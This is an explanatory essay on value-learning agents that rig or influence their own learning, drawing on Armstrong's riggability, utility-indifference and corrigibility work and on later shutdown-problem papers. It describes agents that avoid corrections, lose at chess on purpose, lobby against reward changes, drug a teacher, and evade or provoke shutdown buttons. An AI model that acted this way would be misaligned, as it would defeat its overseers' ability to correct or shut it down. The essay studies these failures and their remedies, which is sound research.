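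Suppose the child is certain that the world is BD. It becomes a banker if it asks its mother and a doctor if it asks its father, so it asks its mother and earns 10, but hardly learns anything from her answer. The learning process is riggable because the child can shift the expected result by choosing which parent to ask.

Now suppose the child thinks all four worlds equally likely. Whichever parent it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. To state this exactly, write R̄(h) for the average of the reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the rule gives them after the history h. A process is unriggable if the sum

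Σₕ P(h | π) R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π, or complete plan of action, and if this remains true from every later point in the history. This is the conservation of expected ethics, restated for reward functions.

The child still has some influence. If the world is BD, asking the mother instead of the father changes the result from doctor to banker, and if it is DB, it does the reverse. These effects cancel only because the child thinks the two worlds equally likely. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a comparison with medical trials. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but it affects every patient. An unriggable process requires only that the agent's choice have no average effect on the reward function, while an uninfluenceable process requires that it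 have no effect in any individual case.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if each world μ comes with its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The child with four equally likely worlds fails this test. After its mother says "banker", the world may be BB or BD, and the rule makes it certain that banking is correct, so banking must be correct in both worlds. After its father says "doctor", the world may be BD or DD, so medicine must likewise be correct in both. But banking and medicine can't both be correct in BD.

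If the child is instead sure that its parents agree, so that only BB and DD are possible, the process is uninfluenceable. Whichever parent it asks, the child only learns which world it is in.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BD is certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |
| All four worlds are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
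| BB and DD are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |

Good's theorem applies in the last case, with the worlds as states. It also covers an unriggable agent, provided that the answer gives no information about how well the agent's later acts would do by either reward function. Asking then doesn't change the average reward function, so the acts the agent would have taken without asking keep the same expected value. If a child refuses a free question, then either its process must be riggable or the answer must also give information about what its acts will achieve.

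### Knowing the answer and not asking

Armstrong and colleagues put the child's problem on a grid four squares wide and three high to see such refusals in practice. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies on the square to the north and a stethoscope on the square to the south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for each move. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square, and the first answer it hears fixes its reward function. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has made ten moves.

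Here the agent can also go straight for the money or the stethoscope without asking either parent. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that it then continues to give the two reward functions equal probability, whatever it expects its parents to say.

The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each situation and corrects its estimates as it goes. The agent could be in 36 situations, since it could be on any of twelve squares and could favour banking, favour medicine or be undecided. The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs and averaged the results. They compared this standard agent with a corrected one, for which the right career is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her.

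In the case closest to the cookie child's, both parents would certainly say "doctor", and the agent knows it. Four plans are worth comparing.

| Plan | Value to the standard agent | Value by the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Take the stethoscope without asking | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask the father, then take the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask the father, then take the money | −0.3 | −0.3 |

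The standard agent learns to go north and take the money without asking. Since nobody has told it "doctor", the money is still worth half of 10 to it, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for moving. Under the doctor function the money is worth nothing, so the agent's true reward is −0.1. The corrected agent goes south at once and gets 0.9.

The agent would choose not to ask even if asking took no time, so the walk isn't its reason. Asking and then taking the stethoscope would then be worth 0.9, which is 4 less than staying silent. The agent would accept any penalty below 4 to avoid an answer it can already predict with certainty.

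The agent can also refuse to ask without being certain of the answer. Suppose it knows that its parents agree, and thinks they would say "doctor" with probability q. Asking the father is then worth 9.7 − 9q, because the agent gets 9.7 after hearing "banker" and 0.7 after hearing "doctor". Staying silent is worth 4.9 whatever q is. If the two answers are equally likely, asking is worth 5.2, so the agent asks. If q is above about 0.53, it stays silent.

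Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the answer changes the money's value to the agent from 10 × ½ to 0. The agent still obeys expected-utility theory, because one can build its learning rule into a single fixed reward function, as with the Cake or Death agent. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from this combined function alone whether the learning process was riggable, so they object to the process rather than the agent's choices.

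The problem comes entirely from the stipulation about silence. Suppose that before asking, the agent's probability that medicine is the right career equalled q, its probability of hearing "doctor". At q = 1 it would take the stethoscope without asking, for a reward of 0.9. It would ask whenever an answer was worth the two extra moves, which is when q is between 0.2 and 0.98.

### Asking when one already knows

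The same rule can make an agent ask a question whose answer it already knows. Suppose the agent is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can't count banking as certainly correct until it has heard its mother say so, so it walks two squares east, hears "banker", and comes back for the money. The trip takes five moves and earns 9.5. The corrected agent also knows what its mother would say, but it goes straight north and earns 9.9.

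This agent gives up 0.4 to be told something that provides no new evidence, while the other agent gave up a good outcome to avoid being told something that would have provided none. Both agents' rules, like the cookie child's, depend on whether the agent is told.

When all four worlds are equally likely, the standard agent asks its father, because he is closer, acts on his answer, and averages 5.2. The corrected agent walks to the mother and averages 5.0. By the mother's standard, the standard agent's true average is only 2.45, because the parents disagree in half the worlds and it then pursues the wrong career. When the parents are sure to agree, the two agents behave identically.

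These verdicts depend on our choice of the mother as the authority. If the father had been the authority in the case where the parents are certain to disagree, the trip to the mother would have earned −0.5 and the corrected agent would have gone for the stethoscope. The verdict on the agent that refuses to ask depends less on this choice, because both parents would give it the same answer. The grid is small enough that we could work out all of these values by hand. The training runs confirm that an ordinary learning method finds the bad plans, but they don't show how often larger systems would.

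### Losing by every standard

The agent that walks to its mother for an answer it already has scores lower on both the banker and doctor reward functions than if it had gone straight north. It gets 9.5 instead of 9.9 on the banker function, and −0.5 instead of −0.1 on the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when some other policy is sure to score higher than its own on every reward function it might learn.

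The simplest example again uses the child who only chooses which parent to ask and knows that the world is BD. It adds a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is correct.

| | Banker function | Doctor function | What the child earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 higher on both functions. But the child asks its mother, because it then becomes a banker and scores 9 on the banker function, which is more than the 1 it would score on the doctor function by asking its father. It would accept any penalty below 9 to ask its mother.

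A reader of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* constructed a more alarming case. An agent can ask a person whether to give them heroin, or give it without asking. If it gives the heroin, it sees their ecstasy and adopts a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, they say no, and it adopts one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Both functions rank asking higher, yet the agent gives the heroin without asking, because giving leads to a reward of 5 and asking leads to a reward of 1. The reader found it odd that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its goal.

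An agent with an unriggable process never behaves this way. Armstrong and colleagues prove it by setting a threshold for each reward function, between the worst result of the better policy and the best result of the worse one. In the penalty example, the thresholds could be 9.5 for banking and 0.5 for medicine. Asking the mother earns less than the banking threshold and asking the father earns more than the medicine threshold, but the child can choose which threshold applies, and banking's is so much higher that asking the mother still earns more. Under an unriggable process, the average threshold is the same for every policy, so a policy that always earns more than the threshold must have a higher average reward than one that always earns less. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore won't choose the worse policy.

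They also prove a kind of converse. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty, even though the learning rule's structure stays the same. The penalty is such a relabelling. Without it, the child that knows the world is BD still rigs its career but loses no reward by either function, since asking reduces reward by the same amount everywhere. The theorem therefore implies that the learning rule can't prevent the agent from sacrificing reward if the rewards happen to be unfavourable, not that every riggable agent is already doing so.

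This test doesn't catch the agent that refuses to hear "doctor". Going north is the best possible plan by the banker function, so no other plan beats it on both functions. A designer who looked only for sure losses would notice the pointless trip to the mother but miss the refusal.

### Unbiased ways to manipulate people

Armstrong had already concluded in 2016 that making a learning process unriggable wasn't enough. He described an agent that thinks two utility functions are equally likely and will learn from people's answers which is right, and he listed five things it could do without shifting its expected opinion.

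1. Ask nobody.
2. Ask casually.
3. Ask emphatically.
4. Build a robot that rewires people at random, so that they give one answer or the other.
5. Build a robot that works out what people are going to answer, then rewires them to give the opposite answer.

The condition permits the last robot only because that robot starts out evenly split between the two answers. If it were 0.9 sure of one answer, reversing what people say would shift its expected opinion from 0.9 to 0.1, and the condition would forbid this. The robot that rewires people at random could still satisfy the condition if it produced the favoured answer nine times in ten.

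An agent may well prefer such a robot to an honest question. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that settle their goals at random because the real process of learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose the two careers are equally likely to be right. An undecided child would choose banking, with an expected reward of 5, while a child whose goal was settled would expect 5.5. If a proper conversation reduced the reward by 0.3 and a coin toss reduced it by 0.1, the child would toss the coin without regard to whether the result was right, provided its rule accepted that result as an answer.

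The reversing robot becomes useful when the relative difficulty of its two goals depends on the circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss will decide which side it plays. On heads it plays white, with a reward of 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black, with a reward of 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent may press a switch that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side the coin assigns it.

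Each reward function has a probability of ½ whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses the switch, it wants white not to win when it plays white, and white to win when it plays black. Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch.

Armstrong found the same flaw in the agent that avoided hearing that the moral option was the hard one. His conditional requirement would also rule out the switch because, given that the agent plays white, pressing the switch lowers the probability that it wants white to win from 1 to 0.

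### Turning an unriggable process into a factual one

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the average reward function depends only on the probabilities of the worlds, which the agent's choices don't affect. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. Two agents that differ only in which of these processes they have would assign the same value to any given policy, so they have the same best policies. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of worlds and some strange reward functions.

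The child example with four equally likely worlds was unriggable but influenceable. We can assign each world a mixture of the banker and doctor functions, R_B and R_D.

| World | Reward function | Value |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the world is BB or BD with equal probability. TheReward functions for these two worlds average to R_B, and their values, 14.5 and 5.5, average to 10. If she says "doctor", the average function is R_D and the value is 1. The child now learns facts about the world, and its behaviour hasn't changed. But in BB the correct goal includes a negative weight on being a doctor, which neither parent mentioned.

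Four worlds aren't enough if the parents write down their answers in advance, the child chooses a parent, and both answers are then revealed. The child then knows exactly which world it is in, so it has nothing left to average over, and BD would again have to favour each career outright. The theorem still holds, but only if we add twelve impossible worlds in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Each of the sixteen worlds has probability 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel, so the child's expectations about what it will observe stay correct.

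A 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, pairs the two-parent scenario with a "ghost scenario" that has only two worlds, one for each answer. In the ghost scenario, the child hears the same answer whichever parent it asks. The two scenarios give every history the same probability as long as BD and DB are equally likely, but changing the odds affects them differently. Suppose BD has probability 0.3, DB has 0.2, and the other two worlds have 0.25 each. The child with two real parents then hears "banker" from its mother with probability 0.55 and from its father with probability 0.45, so it would accept a loss of up to 0.9 to ask its mother. In the ghost scenario, no change in the odds gives the child a reason to prefer either parent.

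We should be careful about treating the theorem as reassurance. It also applies to the chess player, so some uninfluenceable agent with a sufficiently odd set of worlds and goals also presses the switch and loses on purpose. In a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's summary of the paper, a reader objects to uninfluenceability with a less exotic example. The agent in this example is certain from the start that its goal is to make its human teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing the agent does can change this goal, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent may still drug the teacher. The commenter thought this made the mathematical approach a probable dead end and wanted models that separate the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

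The example shows that the property is too weak to make an agent safe. The property is meant to keep an agent from choosing its goal by choosing what to hear, not to guarantee that the goal is good. If a designer attaches the wrong goals to the worlds, the agent will still be eager to learn which of those goals to pursue.

### What a parent would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn what it would have been told under a fixed default policy. They use an envelope as an example. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out which function it is. If they tell it to maximise whatever function will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write one itself. If they tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the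 envelope in an hour had they never switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but this would give it no information about the function it has to maximise.

To apply this to a learning rule, the designers choose a default policy π. For each world, they work out which histories π would produce there and what the rule would conclude from them. The reward functions then have these probabilities in that world, whatever the agent really does:

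P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h)

The default policy on the grid was to go east three times, which leads to the mother and then into the wall. A corrected agent that knows she would say "doctor" already knows that medicine is correct, so it gains nothing by not asking her. This correction is similar to a suggestion by a reader of *Cake, or death!* that possible worlds should include what the programmer would say, but it also fixes the way of asking.

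*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates the need for such a repair with two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a guard at random and believe the answer, which is a proper learning process, though the AI may well learn the wrong thing. It could instead work out which guard is truthful and ask him only once it is sure, but the AI can manipulate this process. If it has nearly identified the truthful guard, expects him to say "cake" and finds death easier to bring about, it can stop investigating before it is sure and so avoid asking him. The repair is to define the correct answer as the one the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked him at once.

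Someone has to choose the default policy, and the agent's behavior depends on that choice. The corrected agent on the grid obeys the mother because the default policy leads to her. If the default had been to go straight for the money, neither parent would have spoken, and the rule would have left the reward function evenly divided in every world. The agent's learning process would still be uninfluenceable, but its designers' standard would count it as correct for the agent to take the money without asking, even when both parents would say "doctor".

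The designers must also define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards for letting users into the secret part of a forum if they know the password. Letting the bot ask users for the password is harmless. But if the bot can word its own messages, it can include the password in the question and then earn the reward for admitting them. To prevent this, the designers must define asking in a way that excludes prompting. This is part of the old, unsolved problem of connecting a program's symbols to things in the world.

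Another drawback is that people can't easily change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, because an agent that can affect whether and how they modify the process can affect which goals it ends up pursuing. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, yet a main reason for having agents learn goals from people was that goals are hard to get right in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are nearly unriggable and easier to specify and change, but don't offer one.

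Riggable processes can also be made unriggable by algebra alone, without asking what anyone would have said. After each action, the designers add a correction to the reward function that restores its expected value. Suppose one action fixes the reward function R, while another lets a fair coin choose between R and R′. If the default is the first action, the corrected coin chooses between 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R. The agent can no longer push the average, but it may end up pursuing a function that none of its designers had proposed. (This is different from compensating an agent for a change in its values, which leaves the new values as they are.)

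Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter reached similar conclusions in their studies of how agents might tamper with their rewards, and Armstrong and colleagues draw on that work. Everitt and Hutter divide an agent's observations into states, which the reward function scores, and data, which give the agent information about the user's reward function. An agent with a riggable process has roughly what they call a feedback tampering incentive. Two of their proposed remedies, one of them counterfactual, are uninfluenceable by the definition above. Armstrong worked out a translation between the two systems. To the agent, the user's reward function is one more unknown part of the environment. The translation shows that an uninfluenceable design assumes a lot, because the function must exist and the data must depend on it in a known way.

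### Does inverse reinforcement learning have the flaw?

Many researchers hoped to avoid these problems by having agents infer people's goals from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In a cooperative version, the person and the machine play a game with a shared reward function that only the person knows. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the machine could manipulate the learning process in both versions. If it assumes the person is perfectly rational, and can predict and steer what they do, it can get them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise.

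The researchers Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor disagreed in the comments, though they accepted that a careless design could go wrong. An undated post on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI, describes a delivery robot that assigns a probability of 0.6 to its user wanting a parcel delivered to his home and 0.4 to his office. The robot maximises the reward function that currently looks best, so it goes out of its way to avoid the restaurant where the user is having lunch, in case he corrects it. This is the naive Cake or Death problem again. One fix is to let the robot's future observations help determine its utility function, as Dewey proposed. The other is to let it learn preferences about its own conduct, since a user would obviously object to a robot avoiding his corrections.

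Christiano argued mainly that a Bayesian agent has no reason to manipulate its evidence if its designers model people's preferences as a fixed fact that causes what people say. He considered an agent that could easily make somebody say that he likes death, and whose designers wrongly assume that people always report their preferences correctly. If the agent recognises that it caused the words, it won't treat them as evidence of his preferences. If it does treat them as evidence, it must believe they reflect a preference it can't affect, so it has no reason to produce them. Christiano said he could not construct a Bayesian agent with the fault Armstrong described.

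In Taylor's example, an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The agent assumes the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have been given heroin. Giving them heroin has an expected value of −1 and wouldn't make a "yes" more likely, so the agent doesn't do it.

In this example, the agent gains from manipulation only if it has a second model that contradicts the first. Say the second model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, while the agent still interprets the request by the 80% rule. A "yes" raises the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so the agent can expect to value the outcome at about 2.3, and it gives them the heroin. Taylor thought this was a very strange design that nobody had recommended.

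Armstrong answered that his agent would also have two models, one to predict what people do and one to work out what they want, but they need not contradict each other. Suppose the second model treats people as perfectly rational, and the first predicts that they will take more heroin if they are given some but not otherwise. The agent can conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. The two models then agree, and the agent still forces heroin on people. Christiano found it quite weird to keep two models, since designers would usually build one that includes people's values. Armstrong added that he had not seen a decent Bayesian model of how behaviour relates to preferences. Christiano agreed that such a model would be very hard to specify, but said this was a different and more direct criticism of the method.

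It was right to separate the two complaints, because an agent that is wrong about what people want may do terrible things without having any reason to avoid their answers. The agent on the grid avoids answers because, under its rule, the parent's reply determines which career is right. If it treated both parents' replies as reliable evidence of which career was right, being certain that they would say "doctor" would be enough for it to go south.

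The argument resumed in 2020, when Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that a machine playing the cooperative game optimally can't rig its learning, because the game is defined to have one true reward function from the start. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* replies that a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour. For example, a function might reward cake if the human says "cake" and death if the human says "death". An agent that maximises this function will try to control what the human says, even though it has nothing left to learn about its goal. Designers can't simply ban such conditional functions, because some of them are reasonable. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and a surgeon may operate if the patient consents.

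Shah agreed with most of this and said he had meant only that an optimal agent wouldn't rig its learning relative to the beliefs its designers gave it. Armstrong accepted this when those beliefs concern things the agent can't influence. But he warned that "start evenly divided between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" sounds like a Bayesian's prior and update, yet leaves the agent free to rig the result. For the child on the grid, "update on what the parents say" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean either that the parents' answer is evidence of which career is right or that their answer makes a career right.

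One participant in the discussion of *Uninfluenceable learning agents* doubted that there is always a fact about what a person values for an agent to find. People's behaviour may be explained by modest preferences they already have, such as wanting to enjoy themselves at the moment. They may have no settled view about how the universe should go in the long run until they have reflected on it, so such a view can't be a cause of what they do now. Another participant replied that these long-run values must already be implicit in how a person thinks, or the person would have no reason to care how the reflection turned out. If the first participant is right, designers who want an uninfluenceable process can't just tell the agent to learn the person's existing values. They have to specify a process of reflection and tell the agent to learn where it would have led, which means choosing a default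 policy for the person as well as for the machine.

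## An agent made indifferent to changes in its values

Designers who want an uninfluenceable learner must first decide which facts make one set of values the right one. Armstrong proposed another remedy that doesn't require this decision. The designers leave the agent's moral probabilities alone and, whenever its utility function changes, compensate it in utility so that it neither gains nor loses by the change.

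### What a change of values costs

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, devised the method for an AI that people don't fully trust. In the example, someone holds a detonator and can blow up the AI if it turns against them. An AI that knows this will try to seize the detonator first, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to whether the explosives go off. A chance event, such as a quantum measurement, decides whether the detonator's signal gets through. For the worlds where it does, the designers subtract the AI's expected utility and add what the AI would have expected in the same circumstances if the signal had failed. The AI then values both results equally, and the designers can make failure extremely unlikely. They don't need to understand the AI's goals or trick it into believing that nobody will use the detonator.

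*Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong's informal account of how to extend the idea to values, begins with a charity donor. Suppose you give £10 a day to the charity you think best, and you think a pound does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If somebody else gives your charity £9, you lose nothing by sending your own £10 to Oxfam. Similarly, Gandhi should agree to become a mass murderer if he is compensated for the difference, by his present values, between what he would achieve as himself and as a murderer. Designers can compensate an artificial agent directly in utility.

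Armstrong gave the exact rule in the second half of his paper on cake and death. The agent maximises a utility function u plus a constant C, left over from earlier payments. When it receives an approved signal to adopt v instead, it starts to maximise

U = v − E(v | u → v) + E(u | u → u) + C

Here u → v is the event that the signal gets through, and u → u is the almost impossible event that the signal fails and the agent keeps u for good. The agent gives up the utility it expects under its new function, v, and receives the utility it would have expected under u if nothing had changed.

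Armstrong first tried subtracting E(u | u → v) instead, the value of the agent's future behavior by its old standards, as the Gandhi example suggests. This fails if v is u − 10. The agent would make the same choices under v as under u, but it would lose 10 by switching, so it would resist. Subtracting E(v | u → v) removes the problem.

Armstrong proved that such an agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and as a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Before the change, its expected value of v is exactly E(v | u → v), so these two terms cancel and leave only what u would have yielded without a change. It therefore doesn't care whether it will become a v-maximiser or a w-maximiser, and it won't give up anything today to make its future goal easier to reach. It also ignores the change when it plans. If it can gain 2 by its present values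 today or 3 next week, it waits, even if it knows that its values will have changed by then and it will let the opportunity pass.

### The same price for asking and silence

The cake-or-death agent's old mixed utility function assigns an expected utility of 1.5 to causing three deaths. With compensation and C at zero, the agent's options have these values.

| | One cake | Three deaths |
|---|---|---|
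| It did not ask | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| It asked and heard "cake" | 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| It asked and heard "death" | 0 − 3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

The best option in every row is worth 1.5, so asking and not asking are worth the same, whatever answer the agent expects. The agent still obeys the answer once it hears it. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" will no longer give up anything to keep the programmer quiet. The same compensation would remove the cookie child's reason to avoid a "no". Asking for the cookie and stealing it without asking would both be worth 1 to the child, so it would no longer give its older sister anything for her silence.

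Compensation also removes the agent's good reason to ask. Asking was worth 2 to an uncompensated agent that thought the two answers equally likely. The compensated agent gets 1.5 either way, so it will refuse to ask if asking lowers its utility by even 0.01. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that the slightest improvement to one of two options always turns indifference into a preference. He contrasts indifference with a preferential gap, where an agent prefers neither option and a small improvement to one of them need not change that.

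Good's theorem still doesn't apply, since the answer changes the agent's utilities. The payments only ensure that it can't lose by hearing the answer.

Compensation doesn't help if the agent never hears the answer. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake", but never hears him say it, still causes three deaths. The designers compensate it only when its values change, and under its learning rule, predicting the answer doesn't change them. Armstrong's conservation requirement, with the repair that treats a known answer as if the agent had already heard it, would have made this agent bake a cake without asking. Indifference removes the agent's motive for avoiding the answer, but the agent still can't act on an answer it only expects. Indifference is therefore much more useful when people volunteer their answers, since the agent won't try to stop them.

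### Armstrong's own verdict

Armstrong later judged indifference by three criteria. A learning agent should want to learn, learn without bias, and not be led by its learning to do harm. He thought ordinary value learners met only the first criterion and indifferent agents met only the last.

An indifferent agent doesn't want to learn. Its learning is also still biased, which is more surprising because the agent has no motive to steer its values. Armstrong identified unbiased learning with the conservation of expected ethics, and compensation doesn't restore that conservation. With compensation, the child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" will no longer give anything up to ask its mother. It asks whichever parent is nearer, so its career depends on where its parents happen to be.

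He deliberately left out the desire to learn. *Proper value learning through indifference* warns that an AI with a strong desire to improve its values might do so in unforeseen ways. Starting with indifference and adding a separate, adjustable motive for learning would be safer.

Readers of that post doubted that this was value learning. One complained that the AI merely lets people force values on it, and that a saboteur could force values on it too. Armstrong replied that designers would specify which conversations could trigger a compensated change, and that the AI would resist any other. Another reader thought that an agent trying to discover its true utility function should always expect to gain by learning more. The answer was that nobody yet knows how to write a safe definition of a true function that the AI can't affect. With a young AI, it is much easier to point to an input field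 that the programmers fill in, and indifference keeps the AI from tampering with that field. This is probably the best argument for indifference over an uninfluenceable design.

### Selling tomorrow's flour

Suppose the agent will choose between one cake and three deaths tomorrow, and knows that its programmer will tell it "cake" tonight. This afternoon a trader offers it something worth 0.01 by its present values in exchange for all its flour. The agent accepts, because by those values it plans to cause deaths and has no use for flour. Tomorrow it will care only about cake and will be unable to bake one. The compensation cancels this loss, so the trade still raises the agent's total: 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5 with the flour, and 0 − 0 + 1.51 = 1.51 without it.

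*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2015) proves a general result of this kind for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down. If the agent values shutting down too little, it will accept some loss to keep people away from the button, and if it values shutting down too much, it will provoke them into pressing it. Compensation makes the agent value the button being pressed and not being pressed equally. Soares and colleagues write this compensation into a single utility function over actions and observations, so the agent remains an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. But until somebody presses the button, it prefers any action that is better by its normal utility function, even if the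 gain is tiny and the loss would be huge if it later had to shut down.

This matters most when the agent builds other machines. In their example, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction site won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button. A compensated value learner could likewise build helpers that keep pursuing its old mixture of cake and death after the programmer has said "cake".

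Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. Armstrong was less confident, and listed successors that lack the updating mechanism among the problems that a small change to his method might resolve. He accepted that the agent would sacrifice its future values, and called this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though he allowed that it might be undesirable. It is hard to see how he could have avoided it, because an agent that saved its flour for its future values would be giving those values some weight, and would no longer be purely maximising its present ones.

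Soares and colleagues found another fault in their own version. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the payoff it would expect given that the button is not pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 given no press, and the compensation gives it 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button could change how the coin landed.

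Armstrong's rule compares a signal that gets through with one that fails by chance. If the designers calculate the payment after the coin has landed, the payment on tails is 0 and the arm gains nothing. But this agent behaves as if every signal to change will fail, so it would take a bet that gains it 0.01 if the signal fails and loses it everything if the signal gets through. Armstrong thought that problems with such counterfactuals might undermine even the safety benefits he had credited to indifference.

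### Wristbands and petrol cars

Later researchers kept the compensation and tried to control its side effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it maximises its reward for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. That plan yields a reward of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.5 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. A compensatory reward between the two jobs cancels what the robot stands to gain at the bar, so it goes back to judging people by how old they look. However, this compensation is unstable, because the robot would expect to lose nothing by deleting it from its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest changing the formula slightly so that the robot would lose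 a little reward by doing so.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, worked out the method in more detail. His agent runs a car factory and at first values petrol cars twice as highly as electric ones. After the agent's sixth action, the public replaces its reward function with one that penalises petrol cars. An uncompensated agent diverts resources to lobbying against the change, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens. The compensated agent doesn't lobby, and Holtman proves that it always takes the action it would take if its goal were never going to change.

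This can make the agent look foolish. In one simulation, just before the change, the compensated agent stops production to build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never uses, even though it can predict the change. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government office that keeps awarding solar-panel subsidies until the day the policy ends, though its staff know the subsidies don't work.

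Holtman regards the blindness as part of the design, because it leaves the decision to the people in charge. The agent that causes three deaths while expecting to hear "cake" is blind in the same way. Designers who distrust its predictions of what they would say may want it to wait for an actual instruction, but then they need to make sure it does nothing terrible while it waits.

The compensation doesn't always stop the lobbying. Holtman adds a second stage in which people who see the factory ignoring their new instructions disable its petrol machinery. The agent's compensation depends on an imagined future in which it ignores those instructions, so it can increase the compensation by delaying the conflict with these people. It lobbies again when its lobbying is moderately effective, but not when it is very effective.

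The two sides still disagree about how much one can prove. In *OK, so we now have n=2 people who read this*, Holtman says that the agent in an earlier paper of his provably meets all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions, plus a sixth, within stated limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of environments that includes an action that permanently raises the agent's own reward. These results are compatible if Holtman's limits exclude such environments, but designers of real agents can't assume that the limits hold.

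*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a flaw in a crude version of indifference, in which an agent that reaches a place where people can shut it down receives the utility it would have expected from that point on. The agent may still go out of its way to avoid the place, or turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button. The paper suggests fixing this by giving the agent the utility it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

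Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce an agent's performance, and that we would need more evidence of agents resisting shutdown to know whether the solutions are worth that loss. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims to avoid the loss. He objects that Holtman's balancing term has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. In his design, the agent can refuse any update without penalty. It scores each action by what it would expect to achieve if it refused all updates, adds a small bonus for accepting them, and considers only this immediate score. It therefore acts as it would have under its old goal, except that it strictly prefers to accept updates. An extension of the design covers any new agents it creates.

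The bonus makes Hudson's agent less fragile than an indifferent one, but the agent gets it for accepting an update, not for asking for one. If the agent's old goal is an even mixture of cake and death, and it knows its programmer would say "cake", it still has no reason to ask, and it causes three deaths unless he speaks first.

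## A chooser who pays not to look into Newcomb's box

The child with the cookie and the agents that learn their values avoided answers because hearing an answer changed what their acts were worth to them. Somebody who cares only about money, and values a dollar the same whatever he has heard, can also turn down free information when his decision to look is linked to what he would see.

### Two ways of weighing an act

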